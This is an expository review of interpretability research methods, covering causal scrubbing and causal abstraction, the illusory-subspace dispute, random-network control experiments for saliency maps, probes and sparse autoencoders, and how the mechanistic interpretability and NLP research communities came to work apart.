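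Geiger and colleagues' 2021 method makes the same swap in the algorithm and the network. In the example above, replacing the total 8 with 5 makes the algorithm answer 15, so the network should answer 15 too. The method's score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps for which the two answers match. If the algorithm and the network matched at every step for all possible changes, the algorithm would be a causal abstraction of the network. In practice, the method compares only the final answers, so even a perfect score doesn't prove that every step matches.

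Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 forum post by Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation, makes only swaps that should not matter according to the explanation. For "(2 + 6) × 3", it might take h from "(5 + 3) × 9", where the total is also 8. The answer should still be 24. It also replaces everything that the explanation calls irrelevant with activations from random inputs. It makes all these changes at once, working backwards from the output, and measures how much of the model's performance is left:

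(L₀ − L) / (L₀ − L₁).

Here L is the model's average error after scrubbing, L₁ is its normal error, and L₀ is its error when the correct answers are shuffled. If L = 1.6, L₁ = 1 and L₀ = 4, the formula gives (4 − 1.6)/(4 − 1), or 80%.

The team used this method to test three claims about how a small model checks whether brackets are balanced. The first two claims together preserved 88% of the model's performance, the first and third 84%, and all three 72%. The team also tested an explanation of induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue repeated sequences by predicting "B" after "A B … A". A simple version of the explanation preserved only 35%. Allowing for several other routes by which information could travel raised this to 86%, so the accepted account of induction heads had left out a lot.

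Chan and colleagues argued that random swaps are better than zeros or averages because they keep the usual range of activations and break only the connection with the current input. Morcos and colleagues had already found that setting neurons to their average did more damage in their image networks than setting them to zero.

*Causal Scrubbing* compares the method with causal tracing and with removal experiments on language models, but its discussion of related work leaves out Geiger and colleagues. A reader pointed out the similarity to their work in the comments. One commenter replied that causal scrubbing was "a pretty different algorithm", while another argued that both were versions of the same basic idea. The second reply led Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev to compare the methods carefully in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (2023). Garriga-Alonso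 had co-written *Causal Scrubbing*, and Geiger and Chan gave feedback on the comparison.

| | Geiger and colleagues' method | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Where researchers make swaps | In the network and the algorithm | Only in the network |
| Which swaps they make | Any | Only those that leave the algorithm's values unchanged |
| What should happen | The network's answer changes as the algorithm's does | The network's performance stays the same |

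Jenner and colleagues expect the two methods to agree often, but each accepts some explanations that the other rejects. Causal scrubbing always accepts an explanation in which every part of the network matters and carries all the information about the input, because this explanation permits no swaps. Errors can also cancel out because the method compares average performance before and after scrubbing. If scrubbing makes one answer worse and another better by the same amount, the average does not change.

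Causal scrubbing is stricter in that it treats every route from the input to the output separately. A single run can therefore mix activations from many inputs, up to 51 in the bracket experiment. This can reveal mistakes that ordinary swaps miss, but the computation can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. Both methods can accept an explanation with invented steps if those steps don't affect the output.

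Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, as the team acknowledged. If every text about Paris in a collection is also in French, a Paris detector can be mistaken for a French detector.

The overlap between the two methods looks like independent reinvention, at least of how to test a whole explanation. Redwood added the recursive procedure and a single score for the entire explanation, but the score was hard to use. One author later admitted not knowing whether scores like those above meant that an explanation was mostly right or basically wrong, and considered the method's main contribution to be negative results about existing explanations.

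Researchers in both 2020 traditions, causal mediation analysis and causal abstraction, have tried to unify the methods. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) criticizes researchers for inventing their own tests in most studies and proposes causal mediation analysis as a shared framework. Geiger and colleagues show that mediation analysis is a special case of causal abstraction, and describe causal scrubbing in the same terms.

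### The dispute over illusory subspaces

A network may store a concept along a direction, so researchers also need to swap only part of an activation vector. If b is the vector for the input they want to change, s the vector for the other input and v a direction of length 1, the new vector is

b + (s·v − b·v)v.

This swap gives b the same reading along v as s and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses gradient descent to find one or more directions for which such swaps produce the answers an algorithm predicts.

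In 2023 Makelov and colleagues argued that this search can find illusory structure. This can happen even in a tiny network that receives a number x, computes three neurons with activations (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second neuron plus the third. The output is x, and it comes entirely from the third neuron, because the first has no effect on the output and the second is always 0.

We can also swap along v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), which excludes the third neuron. The activations are (1, 0, 1) for x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) for x = 5. Replacing the first vector's component along v with the second's gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the network stored x along v. This happens because the first neuron carries information about x, and the swap transfers it to the second neuron, which is normally inactive but can affect the output. Swapping either neuron alone would change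 nothing. A removal test would not expose the problem either. Removing the component of (1, 0, 1) along v gives (0.5, −0.5, 1), for which the output is 0.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such structure is real. This is true in the sense that the second neuron can control the output. One of Wu's co-authors later described the disagreement as being about whether the structure matters if no input could ever make the network use it. That depends on the researcher's purpose. A researcher who wants to control the output can use v, but it doesn't help an AI safety researcher who wants to know why a model gave an answer, because it gives a false account of how the network normally computes that answer.

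Researchers can catch some accidental findings by testing a direction on new kinds of input or by running the same search on a random network. But new inputs don't help with the tiny network above, because the swap works for every x. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that sufficiently powerful nonlinear methods can find almost any structure in a network. A successful swap is therefore stronger evidence when researchers chose the location in advance than when a program searched for a direction that made the swap succeed.

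### How much a circuit says about its task

Researchers usually test a circuit by removing it, which should harm performance on the task, and by keeping only the circuit, which should preserve performance. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) also require that the same parts recur across examples of a task, and that removing them harm performance on that task more than on others.

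The researchers studied five language models and six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. Swapping each part's activation separately would have taken too long, so they estimated the effects with two faster methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Both multiply the change in an activation by an estimate of how strongly the output depends on it. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of parts with the highest scores. They defined a task's circuit as the parts kept for at least half of its examples.

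| Parts | Method | Typical share of an example's parts that belong to the task's circuit | Extra harm to the circuit's own task (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

The last column compares the accuracy lost when a task's own circuit is removed with the average lost when other tasks' circuits are removed. Circuits made of large components were consistent but hardly specific to their tasks. Building circuits from neurons instead made them specific, but they were no longer consistent. In one model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks that probably do general processing every task needs. In a preliminary test on another model, features from sparse autoencoders behaved much like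 neurons.

Even a low figure of 4% represents about 900 neurons, since each model had at least 229,000 and each example's list therefore contained at least 22,900. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for grammatical agreement. A small core of neurons could therefore account for much of a model's performance on a task while the rest of the list varies from example to example. But neurons remained much less consistent than large components at every list size that Li and Subramani tried, including shorter ones.

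The choice of method affected the circuit even more than the choice of task. For large components, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap (intersection over union) of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. A circuit diagram may therefore reflect the method that produced it as much as the task it is supposed to explain.

The results also weaken an argument from earlier studies, which took shared components as a sign that two tasks use the same algorithm. Addition and science questions share many components, but they hardly require the same algorithm. Removing a whole circuit of large components to eliminate one dangerous ability would probably damage many harmless abilities. The finding applies less directly to methods that change only a direction in the activations, since two tasks can use different directions within the same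 component.

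## Control experiments with random networks

The dispute over illusory subspaces showed that a search for causal structure can find structure the network never uses. Other methods can mislead in similar ways. Researchers can often catch such errors by running the same method on a network that has learned nothing. If the results are just as good, they are not evidence of what the original network learned in training. The best-known control of this kind is a neuroscience study that used a dead fish as its subject.

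### The dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. The scanner measures a signal in small cubes called voxels. For each voxel, they tested whether the signal changed when a photograph was on display. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the test, and some of them formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

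The error came from the number of tests. The researchers used a threshold of 0.001, so a voxel with no real effect had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. With 8,064 voxels, about eight should pass by chance. If the voxels were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁶⁴, or more than 99.9%.

The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive below 5%, each voxel would need a p-value below 0.05/8,064, or about 0.000006. Bennett and colleagues used two less strict corrections, and no voxel passed either, even at very lenient settings.

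Every major software package for brain scans already included such corrections. In a later journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 relevant studies from 2008 in *NeuroImage* used them, but only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session did.

### Saliency maps from random weights

The simplest saliency map for an image classifier shows the gradient of the class score. Later methods modify this calculation, often to make the map clearer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of a large classifier with random numbers in 17 stages, working from the output back towards the input, and compared the maps at each stage with the originals.

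| Method | How it computes the map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in the class score for each pixel | Map changes (pass) |
| Grad-CAM | Activation maps of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their gradients | Map changes (pass) |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to 0 at each ReLU on the way back | Hardly any change (fail) |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Product of the previous two | Hardly any change (fail) |
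| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Gradients multiplied by pixel values | Signs change, but the map looks similar |

The last row is easy to explain with an example. Suppose five pixels have the values (0, 0, 1, 1, 0), where the 1s belong to a handwritten digit. If a trained network's gradient is (2, −1, 3, 2, 1), multiplying it by the pixel values gives (0, 0, 3, 2, 0). If a random network's gradient is (−1, 3, −2, −1, 2), the product is (0, 0, −2, −1, 0). Both products are zero outside the digit, so someone who looks at the sizes and ignores the signs will see a sensible explanation whatever the network has learned.

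In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained small networks on pictures of digits with shuffled labels. The networks memorized over 95% of the training examples but did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided backpropagation and integrated gradients still highlighted most of the digit. The researchers also found that some saliency maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a classical program that uses no trained network.

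A 2018 theoretical study by Nie and colleagues had already cast doubt on guided backpropagation, concluding that it partly reconstructs the input picture. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps", published the same year, cites that study and adds a simple test that anyone could apply to any saliency method.

The outcome of the test depends on the pictures, however. If a photograph shows one object on a plain background, a correct explanation and an edge detector will both outline that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures with several objects, only one of which determines the label. In these tests, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in trained networks and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed, as did the plain gradient. Its failure in 2018 therefore shows that a plausible map of an ordinary photograph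 is poor evidence of what the network uses, but not that the method's maps never depend on the network.

Passing the randomization test is also weak evidence that a method explains a network. A program that used the network's weights to generate random dots would pass, because new weights would give new dots, but the dots would explain nothing. Researchers still use the test as a minimum requirement. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new type of image classifier, whose maps changed considerably when the weights were randomized.

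### Random encoders and control tasks

Language researchers were running similar controls at the same time. Zhang and Bowman published *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* in September 2018, a month before the saliency paper appeared. According to a summary by Hewitt and Liang, Zhang and Bowman found that probes could predict parts of speech from untrained LSTMs almost as well as from trained ones. The trained networks were clearly better only when the probes had less training data.

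Zhang and Bowman also found that a sentence's words were easier to identify from the untrained networks than from the trained ones. This suggests that a probe can succeed by identifying each word and assigning its most common part of speech, even if the network has learned no grammar. That assignment is usually correct without context.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorize. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always have tag 31, for instance, and "the" tag 7. No network could have learned these tags from ordinary text, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They then defined

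selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 20 on the meaningless one. On the harder task of finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a large probe scored 92.3% on the real structure and 93.0% on an arbitrary rule. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

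Selectivity also changed the comparison with an untrained network. For a linear probe the results were:

| Network | Accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.3% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer reaches 96.6% accuracy, almost no better than a probe on a network with random weights. But word identities are harder to read from the second layer, so its probe probably relies more on grammatical information that the network has computed.

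Other researchers soon criticized the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, while its random tag in the control task never changes, so the best strategy there is to memorize each word's tag. The control task therefore differs from part-of-speech tagging in more than whether the network could have learned it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which makes the choice of probe size less important.

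*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that success on random tags need not come from the probe alone, since it also depends on what the network's activations contain. The paper reached this conclusion after its own method, which uses prompts to extract parts of speech from a language model, scored 74.48% on random tags. That score made the method look unselective, even though another test had suggested the opposite. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the network. Hewitt and Liang's own comparison of layers supports this, because the same probe memorized more easily from some layers than from others.

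The controls in vision and language seem to have developed separately. Adebayo and colleagues don't cite Zhang and Bowman, and Hewitt and Liang don't cite Adebayo and colleagues. But Adebayo's paper and Hewitt and Liang's paper both discuss a 2017 study in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that neural networks can memorize random labels. Moritz Hardt co-wrote both that study and Adebayo's paper.

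Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a baseline for probes, and researchers have adapted them to test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes in the main experiments beat their controls.

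### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Some of the first researchers to use SAEs on language models did run such a control. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared trained and random one-layer models and found that automatic explanation scores distinguished them well. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess-playing model than from a random one. Cunningham and colleagues instead compared their SAE's features with random directions in a trained model, so their comparison could not show what training had contributed.

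Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended the control to larger models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In some copies they also randomized the token embeddings. For each of 100 features per SAE, a language model wrote an explanation and then used it to judge which highlighted tokens really activated the feature.

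The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest, consistent with Bricken and colleagues' finding. So the earlier control was sound, but its result did not hold for larger models.

Heap and colleagues also replaced the trained model's embeddings with fresh noise at every token, so that two occurrences of "Paris" no longer had the same vector. The scores fell almost to chance. This helps explain why random networks scored so high. Without the noise, a random network still receives the same vector for "Paris" each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that token, and "the word Paris" correctly explains it.

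The mathematics of sparse codes points the same way. If an input vector is x = Dz, where z is a sparse code, then multiplying it by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions change from D to WD, but the code z stays equally sparse. Random weights can therefore preserve structure from the input without any training. Heap and colleagues also found that small random networks with ReLUs can make their inputs look sparser, but left open which effect matters more in transformers.

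A high score on a random network therefore means that the score doesn't distinguish a simple property of the text from something the model has learned to compute. It doesn't mean that the SAE has invented its features, or that the features of a trained model are false. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may still capture more from trained models. In the paper's first title they claimed that SAEs "can interpret randomly initialized transformers", but in the current one they fault the metrics.

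The entropy of the tokens that activate a feature did differ between the trained and random models. A feature that is active on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In the random models it stayed low, so most features still represented one or a few tokens. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction, since a feature that responds to unrelated tokens would also have high entropy.

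Heap and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues as the model for their control, but cite neither Zhang and Bowman nor Hewitt and Liang, although their own finding is closer to this language work. In both cases, a network with random weights preserved the identity of words, and the resulting high score could be mistaken for evidence of learning.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model as it was and randomized part of the SAE instead. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions, mainly on Gemma 2 2B:

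- **Frozen decoder.** The features' directions are random and never change.
- **Frozen encoder.** The directions that determine when each feature is active are random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The features' directions start out random and can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

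The soft-frozen SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones. In one comparison, they reconstructed 79% of the variance in the activations, while ordinary SAEs reconstructed 85%. In another, their automatic explanations scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They were also at least as good at editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French.

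"Soft-frozen" directions are far from random. The model's activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions, in which two random directions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point. This leaves training a lot of room to move features towards real concepts.

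The stricter versions, which freeze either the decoder or the encoder, are better controls, and they did worse on several tests. They reconstructed only 58% and 60% of the variance. On editing facts, the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 and the frozen encoder 0.63, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features had explanations that scored above 0.7.

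The exception was detecting a concept, such as a news topic, with a single feature. The SAE with a frozen decoder matched an ordinary SAE's score of 0.70, and the one with a frozen encoder scored 0.65. Chance would give 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by luck. This resembles the problem in the salmon study, although a random direction that happens to be near a concept's direction may really detect that concept in new texts.

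These results show how little some tests depend on the directions an SAE learns, but not what the language model's training contributed, because the model was trained in every case. An experiment with artificial data makes the first point more directly. Researchers mixed 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, into 100-dimensional vectors. Three of four types of SAE reconstructed about 71% of the variance but found only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth type, which keeps the k largest entries for each input, found 43%.

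Korznikov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues, but not Adebayo and colleagues, whose title theirs closely resembles.

### Random baselines for causal methods

Some researchers used random networks from the start. When Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search in 2023, they also ran it on random networks. Several follow-up studies made similar comparisons. In 2024, Aryaman Arora and colleagues adapted selectivity to interventions.

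The structure found in random networks did not generalize meaningfully to new cases, so one of Geiger's co-authors considers testing on new cases the best protection against such spurious findings. But researchers who use every relevant example in the search have none left to test on.

### A statistical framework

Méloux and colleagues propose a common approach to all these methods in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). They treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, which researchers should report with its uncertainty and test against a stated alternative. The simplest alternative is a random network. One runs the method on the trained network and on B random ones, counts the n random networks that score at least as high, and computes

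p = (1 + n)/(B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

Méloux and colleagues applied this test to probes on BERT. Probes on every layer predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but none differed significantly from probes on 100 random versions of BERT. Presumably words such as "terrible" remain recognizable after passing through random layers. Probes for parts of speech did better than those on the random networks only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is already in the input.

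The salmon analogy does not hold here. The fish had no response to the photographs, and correcting for the number of tests removed the false result. A random network does carry information about its input, so a probe's success can be real without being evidence that the network learned anything.

The choice of control also determines what a test can show. Méloux and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. As a control, they randomized the layers but kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. This fell to about 38% by the last random layer, while the trained layers did significantly better. Because both networks had the same embeddings, the comparison isolates what the trained layers add, which a comparison with a fully random network could not do.

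Researchers can also shuffle labels, use a partly trained network or rotate a layer's activations at random. Bau and colleagues used such a rotation in 2017 to test whether AlexNet's neurons were special directions. Many of these controls take little compute, but controls for SAEs take more if each needs its own training run. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU to train each SAE, so 20 controls would take 240 hours even for a small language model.

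Méloux and colleagues regard comparison with random networks as a weak test, because it can't show which of several good explanations is right. Suppose a network copies its input x into two neurons, a and b, and outputs the larger of the two. For positive inputs, a circuit with only a or only b reproduces the output perfectly. Both explanations would beat a random network, and neither is simpler than the other. Changing one neuron at a time rules out both. If x is 3 and we set b to 5, the output becomes 5, but the circuit with only a predicts 3. Setting a to 5 rules out the circuit with only b in the same way.

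Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to specify which questions an explanation should answer, which explanations they will consider, and how they will measure errors. If several explanations answer the questions equally well, researchers should report all of them or ask more demanding questions. Méloux and colleagues call the framework tentative and exempt exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. Their experiments cover only probes, so the case for using the framework on circuits and SAEs still rests mostly on argument.

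## Why the communities worked apart

Heap and colleagues studied language models, but they based their control on a computer-vision paper and left out closer work on language. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace many such gaps to what they call a historical accident. Mechanistic interpretability began in computer vision, and when its researchers moved to language models, they did not engage with the people already studying those models.

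### A name coined for computer vision

In the late 2010s, many of Chris Olah's colleagues at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, distrusted saliency maps. Shortly before Olah left, a senior colleague remarked that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah recalled this in 2024, in posts that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote. He explained that the word "mechanistic" was an attempt to get such people to give the field a second look by making clear that the study of circuits had little to do with saliency maps.

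This contrast made sense in computer vision, where saliency maps dominated and few people were trying to work out a network's algorithm from its weights. It made less sense in language processing, where researchers sometimes borrowed saliency maps but mostly relied on probes and other methods that mechanistic researchers use today. The Circuits researchers were therefore continuing an existing field when they turned to language models in 2021. Earlier studies had described single attention heads, and the 2022 work on induction heads extended this by explaining how pairs of heads work together. Anyone who thought "interpretability" meant saliency maps had little reason to look for the older research on the insides of language models.

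In 2021 Elhage and colleagues compared mechanistic interpretability to reverse engineering, in which a programmer recovers readable source code from a compiled program. The word has since acquired several meanings, which Saphra and Wiegreffe sort into four:

| Sense | What counts as mechanistic | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | The account of induction heads |
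| Broad technical | Any research that describes a network's internals | A probe for parts of speech, with no causal test |
| Narrow cultural | Any research by the mechanistic interpretability community | A forum post by one of its members, whatever the method |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research, especially on language models | A saliency map |

These senses can conflict. The activation swaps that Vig and colleagues made in 2020 are mechanistic in the narrow technical sense but not in the narrow cultural one, because the team had close ties to NLP. In his 2022 guide, Neel Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic but not the paper by Meng and colleagues that he credited with the technique. He wrote that the field "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. Some researchers would prefer an even stricter technical sense, which requires a complete causal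 path from the model's input to its output. That would exclude most early mechanistic work, including the work on induction heads.

Saphra and Wiegreffe took part in the history they describe, and their account relies heavily on social media posts. But they discussed the paper with Olah and Nanda as well as with NLP researchers, so people from both sides had a chance to object.

### Where researchers published

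Mechanistic researchers had their own forums, blogs and chat groups, as well as invitation-only workshops. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the first papers labelled as mechanistic interpretability appeared at an academic conference in 2023. Until then, mechanistic researchers may have taken the silence on their forums as a sign that NLP researchers weren't interested, while many NLP researchers did not know the work existed.

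Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also blame blogs and forums for the separation, and write that an NLP interpretability community formed as a result, mostly unaware of mechanistic research. They get the order of events wrong, because BlackboxNLP first met 16 months before the first Circuits article appeared.

The history of activation patching suggests that publication venues only partly explain the separation. Geiger and colleagues published a version of the technique at BlackboxNLP in 2020, where few mechanistic interpretability researchers would have seen it. But Vig and colleagues published theirs at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and Nanda still credited the technique to a later paper.

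NLP researchers did try to make contact with mechanistic interpretability researchers. Catherine Olsson, lead author of the work on induction heads, was one of three invited speakers at the 2022 BlackboxNLP workshop (Bastings, Belinkov et al., 2022). In 2023 Belinkov publicly asked mechanistic researchers to submit their work to NLP conferences, and BlackboxNLP held a panel discussion with some of them. Nanda conceded at the panel that the mechanistic community's new interest in peer review had not extended to specialist NLP venues. Late in 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe reported that mechanistic researchers still rarely attended those venues.

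ACL's rules contributed to the separation by restricting how authors could post and publicize a paper before review, which put off people who were used to sharing results immediately. In a 2023 post, Michael Saxon complained that many people studying language models ignored the ACL literature, and he blamed policies that drove young researchers to other conferences. ACL has since dropped the restriction.

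### The fear of speeding up AI

Some AI safety researchers had another reason to avoid journals and conferences. They worried that learning how a model works might also help people build a more powerful one. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, who had worked on causal scrubbing, discussed this worry in a 2023 forum post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* They thought that the more a tool revealed about a model, the more useful it would probably be both for safety and for building stronger models. They knew of very few cases in which interpreting a network had led to a more capable one, but the methods may just have been too weak to help yet.

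Hobbhahn and Chan recommended sharing the riskiest findings with a few trusted people at first and publishing the rest widely. They also considered mechanistic work especially suitable for academic venues, because it is less speculative than other safety research.

The people they consulted disagreed. Nate Soares wanted a large interpretability community that shared its research internally but not with the rest of the world. Nanda opposed secrecy, wanted academics to join the field, and thought newcomers worried about the issue far too much. In the comments, one reader argued that publishing Anthropic's work on transformer circuits had probably done harm, because it could inspire better architectures. Another replied that interpretability researchers published too little for wider audiences.

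This debate shows that the fear was real, but not that it kept much research out of academic journals. The fear also doesn't explain well why researchers posted on forums, since anyone can read LessWrong, including the companies building AI. Researchers seem more likely to have posted there because it was convenient and had a ready audience.

### How newcomers learned the field

Many people entered mechanistic interpretability through the MATS training programme, which Saphra and Wiegreffe describe as a major entry point since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. Others first heard about the field at student societies that discussed the risk of human extinction. An NLP student usually has a supervisor who remembers the debates about probes, but these newcomers often had nobody to tell them about earlier work on a method. Rumbelow and Watkins, for example, developed their prompt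 generation method at MATS but did not mention the earlier attempts to do the same for text.

Popular introductions to interpretability often begin their account of language models in 2021 or 2022. Newcomers who rely on them miss the first language probes (2016), the sparse autoencoder for word vectors (2017), the controls with untrained networks (2018) and the first activation swaps (2020). People who learned the field from these introductions may repeat the omissions when they write their own.

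The safety researcher who objected to the terms "polysemanticity" and "superposition" reported often hearing colleagues advise beginners to start projects rather than read much. This is one person's recollection. Such advice can be sensible, since people learn research mainly by doing it, but it is more harmful in a field whose older literature uses different terms, because a beginner who needs an earlier result won't know what to search for.

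The same critic used *Toward Transparent AI*, a large 2022 survey that the critic had co-written with Räuker and others, to argue that the community's reading was narrow. Only one of the survey's 21 subsections was about circuits, and the AI safety community had produced a significant part of the work in only four. Someone who read only that community's work would therefore have missed most of the survey's topics. But the count depends on how the survey divided up the field, and it gives a topic with ten papers the same weight as one with a hundred. Because it measures only what the community wrote, it also doesn't show what its members read or cited, or whether the missing topics would have been useful to them.

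*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), a forum post by a researcher in the field, argues that mechanistic interpretability took nearly all of its concepts and methods from neuroscience and early research on neural networks. Researchers look for the inputs that most activate a neuron, as Hubel and Wiesel did with brain cells in 1959, and they remove activations much as neuroscientists burn or cool part of a brain.

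The post also describes ideas that mechanistic researchers adopted late. Neuroscientists had known since perhaps 1998 that a single brain cell can respond to several unrelated things, which they call mixed selectivity. Mechanistic researchers nevertheless treated polysemantic neurons as a crisis, and they took up sparse coding, already a standard method in neuroscience, only in 2022 and 2023. The author admits that these claims are loose and partly subjective, but they fit Cunningham and colleagues' reference list, which includes the research on vision but not SPINE. Similarly, the post's own history of the years up to 2021 covers several studies of image networks but leaves out the research on probes.

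Money helped the community grow without support from the older field. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, have given millions in grants for mechanistic research. Saphra and Wiegreffe don't compare this with the funding for NLP interpretability, so it is hard to say how much difference the grants made. Later, the money and the students it attracted also drew the two groups together by giving NLP researchers a reason to call their own work mechanistic, which led to the word's broadest sense. But researchers can share a label without reading each other's papers, and Saphra and Wiegreffe think this one hides a division that still leads to duplicated work.

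### Computer vision as the default

Computer vision also had a higher standing within machine learning than language processing did. In *Against Monodomainism* (2021), Naomi Saphra describes telling people that she studied "machine learning and natural language processing", while colleagues who worked on image classifiers said only that they studied machine learning. She compares this to the distinction in linguistics between a word's default form and a form that needs an addition, such as a prefix. People likewise treated images as the default subject of machine learning and language as a special application.

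Saphra supported this with searches of Google Scholar:

| Papers searched | Term for vision | Results | Term for language | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 | CVPR, the vision conference | 541 | ACL and its sister conferences | 169 |
| ICML 2020 | MNIST, a set of handwritten digits | 264 | WikiText or Penn Treebank, two text collections | 16 |
| COLT, a conference on learning theory, since 2017 | CVPR | 23 | ACL and its sister conferences | 13 |

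The numbers are rough because the searches count any paper that contains the words, and few of these papers were about interpretability. But the gap is large, which helps explain how researchers trained on images could move into language without expecting to find much existing work there. By the time language models became central to machine learning, the mechanistic community already had its own vocabulary and meeting places.

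### Neglect in several directions

Complaints by NLP researchers can give the impression that only the newcomers failed to read. The reference lists described in earlier sections show omissions in several directions:

| Later work | Field | Relevant work it does not cite | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2017 (TCAV) | Vision | Haufe and colleagues, 2013 | Neuroimaging |
| Hewitt and Liang, 2019 | NLP | Adebayo and colleagues, 2018 | Vision |
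| Baeumel and colleagues, 2023 | NLP | Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023 | Mechanistic |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | Mechanistic | Subramanian and colleagues, 2017 (SPINE) | NLP |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | Mechanistic | Ghorbani and colleagues, 2019 (ACE) | Vision |

Some of these omissions matter more than others. Hewitt and Liang lost little by leaving out a test of saliency maps, but users of TCAV could have avoided wrong results if the method had incorporated the lesson from neuroimaging. A handful of examples can't show how common the problem is. Measuring that would require counting citations across the whole literature.

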